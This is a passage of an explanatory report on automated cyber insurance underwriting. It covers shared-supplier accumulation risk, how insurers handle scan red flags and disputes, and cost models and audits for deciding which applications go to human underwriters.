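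The average US primary cyber policy earns about $2,300 a year in premium, so these policies would bring in $4.6 million a year. The event would cost more than four years of premium, before any expenses or ordinary claims.

An underwriter reading just one of the files would have little reason to object. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance of an unrelated claim in a year, and the provider has a 2% chance of being compromised. The provider adds only 0.1 percentage points to each firm's chance of a claim (2% × 5%) and $200 to the expected annual cost of its policy. The underwriter could include that cost in the premium.

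Without the shared provider, the insurer would expect about 20 claims a year across the portfolio. Random variation would rarely take the number above 35, and a hundred would be practically impossible. With the shared provider, a hundred extra claims arrive together once every 50 years on average. Having careful underwriters review all 2,000 applications would not change this unless they knew how many other policyholders used the same provider.

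Lowering the maximum limit would not help much either. If each claim were close to $200,000, the insurer would still owe $20 million after cutting every limit from $1 million to $500,000. Reinsurance would spread the loss, but the same few reinsurers may cover other carriers whose policyholders use the same provider.

A rule based on the whole portfolio could work. In this example, each new policy adds $10,000 to the expected cost of a compromise at the provider (5% of $200,000). If the insurer is willing to lose up to $15 million in such an event, it reaches that limit at 1,500 policies. The engine could then refer the next applicant, regardless of its security, to whoever manages the portfolio. That person could raise the price, reduce cover for supplier failures, buy more reinsurance or accept the extra risk.

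The model Lloyd's contract provides for this kind of limit by requiring the coverholder to monitor its "aggregate exposures", report them at set intervals and keep them below an annual cap. It leaves the parties to define the term in the schedule. If they count only the total policy limits in each country, the total won't show whether 1,500 insured firms are all customers of one software provider or have nothing in common.

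### Finding out what policyholders share

To apply a portfolio rule, an insurer needs to know which suppliers each policyholder uses. At-Bay collects some of this information on its application form, where applicants name their managed IT provider, their backup vendor, and the products they use for email security, remote access and detecting attacks on their computers. These answers could help At-Bay count shared suppliers even when they don't affect the price. Coalition's form has only two questions, so its engine has to find suppliers through scans and other data. A form short enough for a quick quote may therefore leave the insurer with less complete information about accumulation.

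Scans can fill only part of the gap. They can often identify the software behind a website or the company that hosts it, but not the payroll service that the firm uses internally. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, has argued that a scan can show that a company uses a tool but not what it uses the tool for, as Hinton (2026) reports in *A Carrier Built The Thing Vendors Have Been Selling*. For example, if two firms rent space from the same cloud provider, one for its old marketing pages and the other for its order system, an outage would cost them very different amounts.

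Uddagiri, in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, finds no truly systemic cyber event in 2025 but describes several losses that spread through shared suppliers. That October, a software flaw caused a 15-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, which disrupted thousands of companies, including Slack and Lloyds Banking Group. Moody's sells models of accumulation, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the outage shows how one failure can affect many policies without an attack.

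Policy terms affect how much of such an outage an insurer pays for. Cowbell offers cover for supplier failures on all three of its main US cyber products. If a policy covered AWS and had a 12-hour waiting period, it would pay for at most three hours of lost income from the 15-hour outage. With a 24-hour waiting period, it would pay nothing. Cowbell's Prime 100 Pro has no waiting period, so it could pay for all 15 hours. The difference is small on a single policy, but across thousands of policies it could mean many claims or almost none.

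Competition is pushing insurers towards broader terms. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that some are expanding cover for interruptions at suppliers while prices fall. The broader cover can increase an insurer's accumulation even if it sells no more policies.

### Changing the rules for a whole portfolio

In September 2026, Mosaic Insurance, a Bermuda-based carrier, launched HALO, a system that connects automatic quoting to portfolio data. Its first product, available through wholesale brokers in North America, combines cyber and technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover for small and midsize firms. Eligible applications can go from quote to policy in minutes, but exceptions and more complex risks go to underwriters.

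George Cole, who leads this business at Mosaic, emphasised that HALO shows where exposure is building up across industries, technologies and service providers, so that Mosaic can adjust the rules for the next application. The company can test and change prices, coverage rules and the kinds of business it accepts within 24 to 48 hours, so the split of work between the engine and the underwriters can change every few days. According to Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* (2026), Mosaic can also turn recurring requests from brokers into standard features, so that they don't create more referrals.

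Hinton points out that it is unclear from the announcement whether HALO monitors policyholders' systems from the inside or only scans them from outside. Mosaic has used internal security data in some of its underwriting since 2023, through a partnership with the company Safe Security, but this doesn't establish that HALO uses such data. It is also unclear from Cole's description whether the engine stops by itself when too many policyholders depend on one provider, or whether staff have to notice the problem and change a rule. The system is too new for its losses to show whether it works.

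PHP2Shell, a pair of serious software flaws that emerged in October 2026, gives some idea of how much a 24-to-48-hour change could achieve. The flaws let an attacker who hasn't logged in run code on a web server that uses PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known. *NSA warns of critical website flaw* (Sellers, 2026) describes this as the scenario that cyber insurers fear most, because it could affect thousands of policyholders at once. PHP's developers released fixes on October 21, but Amazon had seen attempts to exploit the flaws four days earlier, according to *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026).

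If an insurer had started changing its rules when the fixes came out, the new rules would have taken effect on October 22 or 23, five or six days after the first known attempts. They would have applied to new applicants, some of whom might have been seeking cover because they had just learned of the flaws, but not to policies already in force.

Quotes that brokers have received but not yet accepted are a further problem, because a fast rule change is less effective if the insurer overlooks them. Under Cowbell's 2024 rules for Prime 100, a broker could get a quote for a policy starting 60 days later, and the quote expired 21 days after that start date, so it could stay open for 81 days unless Cowbell withdrew it. At-Bay can revoke open quotes, which lets it apply new rules to them.

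The insurer also has to decide how broad the new rule should be. If it referred every applicant that used PHP, and applicants resembled websites in general, underwriters would have to review about 700 of every 1,000 applications with a website, which would defeat the purpose of the engine. A narrower rule could refer only firms running an unpatched version, or make proof of the update a contingency. Insurers have little reason to announce that they have tightened automatic quoting, so a temporary rule could easily go unnoticed outside the company and its brokers.

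As of November 4, PHP2Shell had not produced large numbers of claims. Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, considers the delay normal and expects claims to follow.

Some insurers have considered excluding losses from known vulnerabilities, which would limit accumulation by leaving those losses with policyholders. Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) reports the case against this. Henriques explains that Coalition instead notifies policyholders about the most critical flaws, which also reaches firms whose policies are already in force. But Henriques doesn't treat every severe flaw as urgent, because a flaw that attackers never exploit won't lead to a claim.

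## What happens when the scan finds a red flag?

A firm well below every size limit can still fail to get an ordinary automatic quote because of its security, its history or its line of business. At-Bay uses "red flag" to mean a critical vulnerability that the applicant must fix before a policy can start. An answer on the application form, such as one disclosing a recent ransomware loss, can also stop a quote or add a condition to it.

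At-Bay scanned every applicant "to exclude the worst 5-7% of companies," according to its October 2021 slides in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *CS36 Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2022).

### Systems that anyone on the internet can reach

Coalition calls its most serious scan results critical security findings. Coalition's *How to Improve Client Insurability Using Actionable Security Insights*, from October 2023, gives three common examples, each of which is critical when open to the public internet: remote desktop access, login pages for Microsoft Exchange email servers, and the panels IT staff use to manage systems.

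Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) is a Windows feature for using a computer from another location. In *How to Mitigate the Risks of Internet-Exposed RDP*, Gregory (2023) writes that firms must typically take RDP off the public internet before Coalition binds or renews a policy. Gregory, who led Coalition's support centre for security questions, expects this requirement to surprise IT staff who set up RDP as the vendor recommends.

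Coalition's 2020 article *What you need to know about RDP* argues that a visible remote desktop is a risk even when the server has every update and requires MFA. A flaw called BlueKeep had let attackers bypass the login, and another such flaw could appear. Coalition also believes attackers treat a visible remote desktop as a sign that a firm is worth holding to ransom. An IT manager who thinks updates and MFA are enough may therefore disagree with the insurer about how much the finding matters, even when the scan is correct.

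Coalition reports that policyholders with one unresolved critical finding were 33% more likely to make a claim than those who had resolved theirs. Firms that ignore a warning probably neglect other things too, so fixing the finding may not remove the whole difference. Even if it did, the expected saving would be only about $700 per policy per year, assuming that 1.5% of firms claim in a year and the average claim is $142,000. An insurer could add that amount to the premium, but requiring a fix makes more sense when the fix costs less, as it often does if a firm only has to close a port or restrict who can connect. Some findings probably raise the risk much more than average, which makes requiring a fix more worthwhile.

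### How insurers respond to each kind

The published responses differ by company and by the kind of red flag.

| Red flag | Published response |
|---|---|
| Critical vulnerability | At-Bay: automatic quote, with a fix required before binding. Coalition: secondary review, which can lead to a contingency |
| Exposed remote desktop | Gregory: Coalition typically requires its removal before binding. In 2020, Coalition also listed secondary review and decline as possible results |
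| Earlier incident or claim | Coalition: secondary review. Cowbell: not eligible for Prime 100 |
| Missing MFA | No published decline, referral or contingency. Coalition: possible effect on price |
| Restricted activity | Coalition: secondary review for sensitive industries such as cryptocurrency and healthcare. Cowbell: restricted, with lower limits or less cover in some industries |

Insurers often ask about MFA, but an applicant without it may only have to pay more at Coalition, where the question is optional for most small firms. At-Bay asks whether the applicant enforces MFA for email and for remote access, and Cowbell's UK form asks about five kinds of login. Neither At-Bay nor Cowbell appears to publish what happens when an applicant answers "no".

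Cowbell's 2024 list of automatic changes for Prime 100 has no message about MFA or scan findings, though a bad scan could still have affected the price or led to a decline.

The questions about past incidents also cover different periods. At-Bay asks about cyber events, losses and claims above $10,000 in the last three years, while Cowbell's UK form asks about any cyber incident in the last five. A firm that had a ransomware attack four years ago would have to report it to Cowbell but not to At-Bay. At-Bay asks for details in a free-text box, which suggests that someone reads them, but the company does not say whether a "yes" always leads to a referral.

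Coalition's list of sensitive industries may be out of date. Its newer short form includes a few extra questions for small healthcare firms, so the company may no longer send all of those firms to secondary review.

### At-Bay's switch from referrals to conditional quotes

At-Bay used to send an application to an underwriter automatically when its scan found a red flag. The broker and the underwriter then exchanged emails, and the client typically had to deal with the problem before receiving a quote. At-Bay's broker platform now issues the quote automatically and lists the fixes as contingencies, showing which ones the client must complete before binding, which can wait until afterwards, and how to resolve each one. At-Bay's announcement of the change is undated but was online by November 2025.

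The main benefit to clients is that they see the price before paying for the fix. The change also saves At-Bay labour. If 6% of applicants had a red flag and an underwriter spent half an hour on each flagged application, 1,000 applications would have required 30 hours of work.

Before the switch, an underwriter reviewing a finding ahead of the quote could ask whether it was correct, whether the affected server mattered, and whether the firm had other protections. The engine now sets the condition directly from the finding. At-Bay says the change "significantly reduces" the need for underwriters to step in, so some red flags may still go to a person.

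At-Bay kept the rule that the client must fix the flaw before cover starts. It may also have kept a human check at the end. Its *Guide to Successfully Bind Quotes*, written for developers, says contingencies close only after an underwriter has reviewed them. But another developer guide, *Bind Quotes via API*, says underwriters set all pre-bind contingencies, which is no longer true on the broker platform. Either the API works differently or the guides are out of date. If the platform can now close a red-flag contingency after a clean rescan, a flagged firm could get a policy without anyone at At-Bay reviewing its case.

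The change is least helpful to a firm whose red flag is a mistake. Suppose the scan attributes someone else's unpatched server to a dental practice. Under the old process, an underwriter saw the case and might have noticed the error. Now the practice quickly receives a quote it can't bind, because it can't repair a server it doesn't control. It has to realise that the finding is wrong and find someone at At-Bay to tell.

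### Coalition's secondary reviews

Coalition responds to more than 85% of cyber and technology E&O submissions within four minutes. It sends the rest to secondary review and aims to decide on terms within 24 hours of submission. Triggers for secondary review include security findings, past claims, sensitive industries, revenue above $100 million and requests for limits of $5 million or more.

Some applications go to secondary review only because automated underwriting exceeded Coalition's three-minute time limit. If the company's figures all describe the same applications, up to 15 in 100 get a secondary review, about one of them because of a timeout. A firm whose application times out may have no security problem, yet it could wait a day for an answer. Coalition asks users who see the related error message to report it, since it typically indicates a mistake in Coalition's own system.

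People almost certainly do these reviews. Coalition's 2020 article attributes them to its security and underwriting team, and the company refers brokers with open conditions to an underwriter or its security staff.

A review can end in an ordinary quote, a contingent quote or a decline, though Coalition says declines are rare. Many of the conditions on a contingent quote call for information rather than system repairs. Coalition may ask for more information about an old claim, check what kinds of personal records the firm holds, or have the client confirm details that were only preliminary in the application. These conditions make up for a short application form by letting Coalition collect the missing information after the quote.

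### A referred case at At-Bay

Suppose At-Bay's engine refers a wholesaler that lost $40,000 to ransomware last year. The quote goes into a queue, and an underwriter may take up to 48 hours to review it, depending on At-Bay's agreement with the company that runs the broker's software. The underwriter can decline it or open it for binding, with or without extra conditions.

At-Bay's *Multiple Contingencies or Subjectivities* gives sample conditions. Before binding, the applicant must confirm that every computer has a firewall and that staff use a VPN for all remote access. After binding, it must supply a signed application dated no more than 45 days before the request to bind.

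A scan from outside can't show whether either pre-bind condition has been met, so the wholesaler uploads a document and At-Bay notifies an underwriter. The document may be only the client's own statement. The VPN condition is also broad enough that it could be met by installing one of the two self-hosted products that At-Bay itself has linked to far more claims.

What happens next depends on which conditions are still open when the broker asks to bind:

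- If a pre-bind condition is open, cover does not start, and an underwriter has to review the request. At-Bay puts this at a few business days.
- If only post-bind conditions are open, At-Bay can issue a conditional binder, which is temporary proof of cover. The policy is active, but At-Bay cancels it if the client does not meet the conditions within 30 days.
- If the broker has uploaded the signed application and confirmed that its answers are unchanged, and no other condition is open, At-Bay issues the full policy immediately.

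A case referred on Monday might get a quote on Wednesday and still be waiting for approval the following Monday. The wholesaler could be uninsured for several days if its old policy ended in between. At-Bay's API accepts a start date up to seven days in the past, which could remove the gap between the policy dates, but the wholesaler can't count on approval while it waits.

If At-Bay revokes an open quote, the broker's software can no longer retrieve the security report, so a client who wants to dispute the evidence should save the report while the quote is open.

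Brokers can also request an underwriter's review of a quote the engine has not referred, both at At-Bay and for Cowbell's UK product. This is useful when the engine has misread a business or cut its cover. But At-Bay's underwriter may add conditions to a quote that otherwise needed only a routine signature.

### Contesting a finding

Coalition publishes the most detailed procedure for handling a red flag. The steps depend on whether the scanned firm has fixed the problem, thinks the scan misread the system, or doesn't own the system.

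A firm that has fixed the problem requests a rescan through Coalition Control, Coalition's security dashboard. For a critical finding, the user states how the firm fixed it before submitting the request, according to Coalition's *How do I request to rescan a security finding that I fixed*. According to Coalition's *Simplify contingency resolution with pre-bind access* (2023), a rescan can take up to 48 hours, and Coalition then clears the contingency and issues a quote that the broker can bind.

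Insurers that rely on an outside rating company may have to wait longer for confirmation that a problem is fixed. Bitsight's *What To Do After Remediation* gives a range from immediate confirmation to 11 days, depending on the kind of finding. A client whose policy expires in a week could fix a problem the day it is found and still not have proof before the policy expires.

If the system belongs to the firm but the finding is wrong, the firm can mark it as a false positive. It can also use the dashboard to accept a risk without fixing it. According to Coalition's *How do I view all my security alerts*, these options are available only for findings below the critical level. For a critical finding, the firm has to write to the security support team, so a person handles the disputes most likely to block a policy.

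If a flagged system belongs to someone else, Coalition's *How do I find details and evidence about a security finding* tells the firm to check the "source" field, which shows why Coalition linked the system to it. The link sometimes comes from the firm's own DNS record. A business might stop renting a cloud server but forget to delete the record, which then points to whoever rents that address next. Coalition asks the firm to delete such a record first. If the firm still disputes the link, it can ask Coalition to remove the system and give a reason. Coalition's security team approves or rejects the request within 48 hours. Coalition does not describe any appeal beyond that team.

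A firm can also mute an alert by submitting evidence of protections that the scan can't detect. This stops the emails, but when Coalition wrote the instructions, muting did not yet remove the finding from the firm's risk score.

New applicants may have trouble using these tools because they need access to Control before they are customers. In a 2023 document, Coalition promises access to every organisation that receives a quote, on request through the broker. An undated Coalition help page instead describes access before a policy is bound as a limited release. In both versions applicants get access through their broker, so an applicant with an inattentive broker may struggle to see the technical evidence against it.

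At-Bay's announcement explains how to resolve a contingency but not how to contest one. The best available way to contest one is probably for the broker to request a manual review.

### Findings after the policy starts

Insurers increasingly keep scanning after they sell a policy. In 2021, At-Bay described running outside scans every two weeks, and Coalition scans its policyholders monthly. Mosaic keeps HALO running after binding. Hinton counts at least six proposals, made by other companies between March and September 2026, to build continuous monitoring into cyber underwriting.

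A red flag found after binding has much less effect than one found before. When Coalition detects a critical problem, it immediately notifies the policyholder and the broker, but it assures them that the finding does not affect cover during the policy period. Suppose a firm opens a remote desktop to the internet in the second month of a one-year policy. Before binding, Coalition would typically have refused to cover the firm until it closed the connection. Now Coalition carries the extra risk for the remaining ten months and can only urge the firm to act. Brokers can see whether the client has logged in to Control and can resend the invitation. Coalition's assurance covers only scan findings, so it does not protect a firm that gave false answers on its application.

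If the firm does not fix the problem, Coalition may require it to do so before renewing the policy. Coalition's broker platform lists such findings as "renewal blockers". The list can include problems that were not in the original assessment, because Coalition changes what it looks for as attackers' methods change. A firm can therefore face a new condition at renewal even if it has not changed its systems.

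## How should an insurer decide which cases a person reviews?

Every review takes an underwriter's time, and the broker may place the business elsewhere during the wait. An insurer should therefore refer a case only when the loss a review is likely to prevent exceeds those costs. Insurers publish some of their referral triggers but not the calculations behind them, so the amounts in the examples below are invented.

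### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the engine is about to accept an application. Let *p* be the chance that this is a mistake and *L* the expected cost of the mistake. Without a review, the insurer can expect to lose *p* × *L*. With a review, it pays *c* for the reviewer's time and gives up *h*, the profit it expects to lose through delay. The reviewer corrects a mistake with probability *r*, so an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* remains. Referring the case is cheaper when

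*p* × *L* > *c* + *h* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *h*.

With *r* = 0.5, *L* = $5,000, *c* = $150 and *h* = $40, the insurer should refer a case when *p* is above 190 ÷ 2,500, or 7.6%. If *L* is ten times larger, the threshold falls to 0.76%.

The amounts are invented but plausible. If the average claim is $142,000, an insurer loses about $5,000 a year by pricing a firm as if its chance of a claim were 1.5% when it is really 5%. If a sound policy earns $400 in profit and one broker in ten gives up during the wait, delay costs an average of $40 per sound policy. The value of *r* is the weakest guess, because how often reviewers correct an engine's mistakes is a separate question.

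The effect of *L* helps explain why size ceilings like At-Bay's also apply to well-protected firms. When a mistake would cost $50,000, the probability that the engine's decision is right must be above 99% for it to proceed without human review, and that is hard to establish from a scan and a handful of answers.

Reviewers can also turn down a sound applicant that the engine accepted. If they do this with probability *w*, and a sound policy earns a profit of *G*, the cost side of the formula grows by (1 − *p*) × *w* × *G*. With *w* = 5% and *G* = $400, the threshold rises from 7.6% to 8.3%. An overcautious reviewer who turns down 30% of sound applicants raises it to 11.8%.

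Reviewing automatic declines is much harder to justify financially. An insurer that wrongly declines a sound applicant loses only the $400 profit, and it has made no quote that it could lose through a delay. A $150 review then pays for itself only if the chance of a mistake is above 75%. The formula leaves out what the applicant loses by going uninsured, so an insurer that counts only its own costs will rarely have a person check declines.

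### How base rates fill the queue

To estimate *p* from a red flag, the insurer also needs the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who have the flaw.

Suppose 10,000 firms apply and 2% of them have a serious flaw. The scan catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged and referred | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 180 | 20 |
| No serious flaw | 490 | 9,310 |

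Reviewers get 670 cases, of which only 27% have the flaw, and the scan misses 20 flawed firms. It correctly clears about 95% of sound firms, but there are so many sound firms that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the firms that have the flaw.

A queue that is mostly false alarms can still be worth reviewing. If accepting a flawed firm is always a mistake, *p* is 27% for a flagged case and about 0.2% for an unflagged one, so only the flagged case is above the 7.6% threshold. Reviewing flagged cases saves more than it costs as long as the scan wrongly flags no more than 22% of sound firms.

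Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 3% would still help. The queue would shrink to 474 cases, 38% of them justified, and the insurer would save about $37,000 in reviews and delays. But a rule that flags fewer findings will probably miss some real ones too. With *L* at $5,000, the change saves money overall as long as it lets through no more than 16 additional flawed firms. With *L* at $50,000, the limit is one.

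Base rates vary by flaw and over time. *Risk engineering at Coalition* (Masaki, 2021) reports that the share of Coalition's applicants with an open remote desktop nearly doubled in a year, to 7% in the first half of 2021. At a 7% base rate, the same scan would produce 1,095 referrals, 58% of them justified. For a flaw that one firm in 500 has, it would produce 517 referrals, 3.5% of them justified. Reviewing those 517 would lose money at an *L* of $5,000 but be worth the cost at $50,000. An insurer therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of finding, since a scan with the same accuracy can justify referral for one flaw and not for another.

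### The reject option and learning to defer

The underlying theory began with machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow wrote about them in 1957, and in 1970 he published a paper on the tradeoff between making errors and refusing to answer, which became known as the reject option. Researchers still cite both papers, for example in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025). In underwriting, the reject option corresponds to referring the case to a person, not declining it.

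*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule in its modern form. If a refusal costs a fixed fraction *c* of what a wrong answer costs, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − *c*. With a $150 review and a $5,000 mistake, *c* is 0.03, so the engine should refer any case with more than a 3% chance of error. This threshold is lower than 7.6% because the rule doesn't account for reviewers missing half the mistakes or for lost sales.

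Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually aren't. It cites later work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

Learning to defer, a more recent line of research, also considers how accurate the reviewer is. In its simplest version, the system hands over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model. If an engine has a 70% chance of being right about an unusual business and an underwriter has a 60% chance, the engine should keep the case, even though the case is hard. If the engine has a 90% chance and the underwriter has a 98% chance, the engine should hand the case over, as long as the review costs little enough.

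To apply this rule, the system has to identify the cases where the person does better. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. Underwriters often use such information. They may learn in a phone call, for example, that the client switched off a flagged server last week, but the system can't predict which calls will produce such news. The insurer can still use past reviews to estimate an average *r* for each kind of referral, though this is cruder.

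Estimating *p* and *L* separately also has some support. In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict a model's loss on a given case better by estimating the probabilities first and calculating the expected loss from them than by predicting the loss directly. They tested this on a standard set of small images, which has far more examples than a cyber insurer has claims to learn from.

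### When reviewers are busy

The formula treats each case separately and assumes a reviewer is always available. If the team can review only 100 cases a day and 150 qualify, the insurer has to rank them.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that ranking cases by *p* alone is a mistake. They multiply the risk of an error by how correctable it is and how much it matters, then divide by the cost of review, which closely matches *p* × *r* × *L* ÷ *c*. Suppose the decision on one application has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the underwriter can hardly check the doubtful detail, so *r* is 0.1. The decision on another has an 8% chance of being wrong, and a single email would probably settle the doubt, so *r* is 0.6. If *L* is $5,000 for both, the first review is worth $100 and the second $240.

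Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Both rankings selected almost only wrong answers, but ranking by risk alone picked about 43 that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with about 102 for their method. Their method left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were often hard to correct. The researchers assigned correctability by type of error instead of observing real reviewers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to underwriting.

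The best threshold also depends on the length of the queue, because each referral delays later cases. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost of a referral. If a long queue raises *h* from $40 to $240, the threshold rises from 7.6% to 15.6%. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, similarly show that fixed thresholds for reviewing social media posts waste reviewers' time in quiet periods and overload them in busy ones.

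A threshold that rises with the backlog is dangerous for an insurer because the queue may be longest just after a flaw like PHP2Shell becomes public, when unreviewed acceptances are most likely to be mistakes. Saketos and colleagues' system can only accept an answer or defer it. An insurer can also hold the quote, or issue it with a contingency, as At-Bay does for critical vulnerabilities, which should reduce *h*.

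### When the engine's confidence is wrong

All these rules depend on *p*, and an engine's estimate of it can be badly wrong. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the cases given a 10% chance of error turn out to be errors.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that consistently overestimating or underestimating *p* raises the expected cost of a referral rule. If an engine's estimates are five percentage points too low, a 7.6% threshold refers only cases whose true risk is above 12.6%. The same bias does far more harm at a 0.76% threshold, where only cases above 5.76% are referred. Larger possible losses call for lower thresholds, so they also require more accurate estimates.

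They also tested eight language models on tasks that included approving loans. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was close to its true accuracy, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in a group of online comments.

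These models are well behind today's best, but the remedy the researchers tested doesn't depend on a model estimating its own accuracy well. They trained a small model to compare the cost of an error with the cost of escalating, using an accuracy figure supplied with each case, and its decisions were almost perfect. When they removed the figure, the model generated its own, and its score fell to about 84%. An insurer that uses a language model to recommend referrals should therefore give it measured error rates or have ordinary software make the comparison.

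Automatic decisions can also be accurate on average but unreliable near the threshold. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a system that accepted every answer with a confidence score of at least 0.53 automated 62% of the work, and 95% of the automated answers were correct. If the scores were calibrated, answers that scored close to 0.53 would have been correct only about 53% of the time. An insurer can't tell whether its threshold is right just from knowing that 95% of automatic acceptances are sound, because the referral formula applies to each case.

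Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined models that interpret satellite images. On clear images, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy. As the researchers degraded the images, with cloud or blur for example, this benefit shrank to nothing because the models were making their errors with high confidence. A new attack technique could cause the same problem in an underwriting engine, which would keep giving confident scores based on last year's claims.

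Fixed rules offer some protection, since they don't depend on the score. In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) built a prototype for commercial property and vehicle insurance. It sends a case to a person if the case breaks a "hard stop" rule, however confident the system is, or if the system's confidence falls below 0.80. The prototype applied the hard stops correctly in all the relevant test cases but decided only 70% of the 20 invented scenarios correctly. Twenty scenarios are too few to say much about accuracy. Singh and Bhowmick also acknowledge that a hard stop fails if the software misreads the application.

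Insurers need a separate rule for missing information. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, wrote 635 synthetic applications for small-business policies. In 127 of them, a decisive fact was unavailable from any source, so the right decision was to refer the application to a person. A single language model accepted or rejected about 55 of these, while a version with separate steps for finding and checking missing facts did so in about 20. Cyber insurers that ask only two questions face the same problem and have to decide which missing facts they will accept.

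### Replaying old applications

Before changing a referral rule, an insurer can backtest the new version by running it on past applications. Coalition's *Move fast and don't break things* (2021) describes how the company backtests changes to the rules engine that picks applicants for extra scrutiny by a security expert.

Coalition stores all the inputs and outputs of its live models. To test a change, it runs the proposed version on the stored inputs, using the same code it would use in production. This avoids the common problem of a model behaving differently on an analyst's laptop than with real customers. Staff then check which applicants the change affects, how much and why.

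The engine works by rules, so it records the exact reason for each referral. Coalition puts these reasons in a table that compares the current rules with the proposed ones. An invented version, based on the 10,000 applicants above, might look like this:

| Reason under current rules | Proposed: no review | Proposed: server flaw | Proposed: remote desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9,330 | 0 | 0 |
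| Server flaw | 196 | 192 | 12 |
| Remote desktop | 0 | 0 | 270 |

Each row shows what happens to one group of applicants. Of the 400 referred for a server flaw, 196 no longer need a review, 192 stay in the queue for the same reason, and 12 stay because they also have an exposed remote desktop. The zero at the start of the last row matters most, because it means a person would still review every firm with an exposed remote desktop.

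To reduce the strain on its security team, Coalition changed its engine to ignore certain false positives for a serious vulnerability. In the backtest, the change removed a few hundred policies from the review queue, and no quote with a "really bad vulnerability" got through by mistake. Coalition did not publish the size of the queue, so the share of work saved is unknown.

The test is good at catching programming errors and unintended side effects. It is much weaker evidence that the new rule is safe, because both versions use the same scans. In the invented table, the 20 flawed firms that the scan missed are among the 9,330 in the first row, and comparing the two rules will not identify them.

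Claims could reveal such mistakes, but they arrive slowly. Masaki put Coalition's claims frequency at 2.4% in 2021. At that rate, 300 policies released from the queue would produce about seven claims a year. If the released firms were 50% riskier, they would produce about 11, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Past reviews also affect the claims record. If a reviewer made a firm close its remote desktop and the firm then had no claim, the record can't show what would have happened without the review. An insurer could wrongly conclude from the lack of a claim that the review was unnecessary.

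The largest gap concerns applicants the insurer never covered, because it doesn't see their losses and so can't check whether it was right to decline them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayments only from people who got a loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a lending model on approved borrowers gives a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

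Lenders sometimes fill in the missing outcomes by guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, developed a method for this and found that it could improve credit scores only modestly. They had more success correcting how lenders evaluate a model.

Missing outcomes for applicants an insurer didn't cover can make its estimates very uncertain. Suppose an insurer covers 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 2.4% of those covered make a claim. The rate for all applicants would be 2.2% if none of the other 1,000 would have claimed, and 12.2% if all of them would have. The insurer's records are consistent with both rates. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the average of the worst losses, which matters more to an insurer than the number of claims. It also shows how to choose which additional outcomes to collect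 to narrow the range most for their cost.

### Auditing cases the engine would pass

A random audit can find mistakes that a backtest can't. The insurer randomly picks some of the cases the engine would accept on its own and has a person review them. If staff picked cases that looked odd, the insurer would learn little about the rest.

The auditor needs information the engine didn't have, such as proof that a backup restore worked or a call with whoever runs the firm's systems. An auditor who only rereads the scan will probably miss the same flaws the engine missed.

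The threshold determines how many audits the insurer needs. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no mistakes, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true mistake rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. About 40 clean audits are enough to show that the average unreferred case is below the 7.6% threshold for small policies. The 0.76% threshold for large policies requires about 400 clean audits, which would cost $60,000 at $150 each. Even with the low error rate in the base-rate example, a sample of 400 would more likely than not contain at least one flawed firm, and the insurer would then need a larger sample. Because these figures describe the average case, the insurer should also take extra samples from cases that only just avoided referral.

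An insurer can also use audits to adjust the threshold automatically. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person reviews every case below a confidence threshold and spot-checks the rest at random. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds a mistake, which sends more cases to review, and falls slightly when a reviewer finds a mistake in a case below it. Over time, this keeps the share of mistakes that escape review close to a chosen target, even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated. The guarantee assumes that reviewers catch every mistake in the cases they check.

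The guarantee is also weak when mistakes are rare. One part of the possible gap between the target and the result is 1 divided by the product of the spot-check rate and the total number of mistakes. With 200 flawed applicants and a 2% spot-check rate, that part alone is 25 percentage points. Raising the rate to 10% cuts it to five points, but adds about 930 audits to the 670 referrals in the base-rate example. Gibbs and colleagues suggest a different error measure for such cases.

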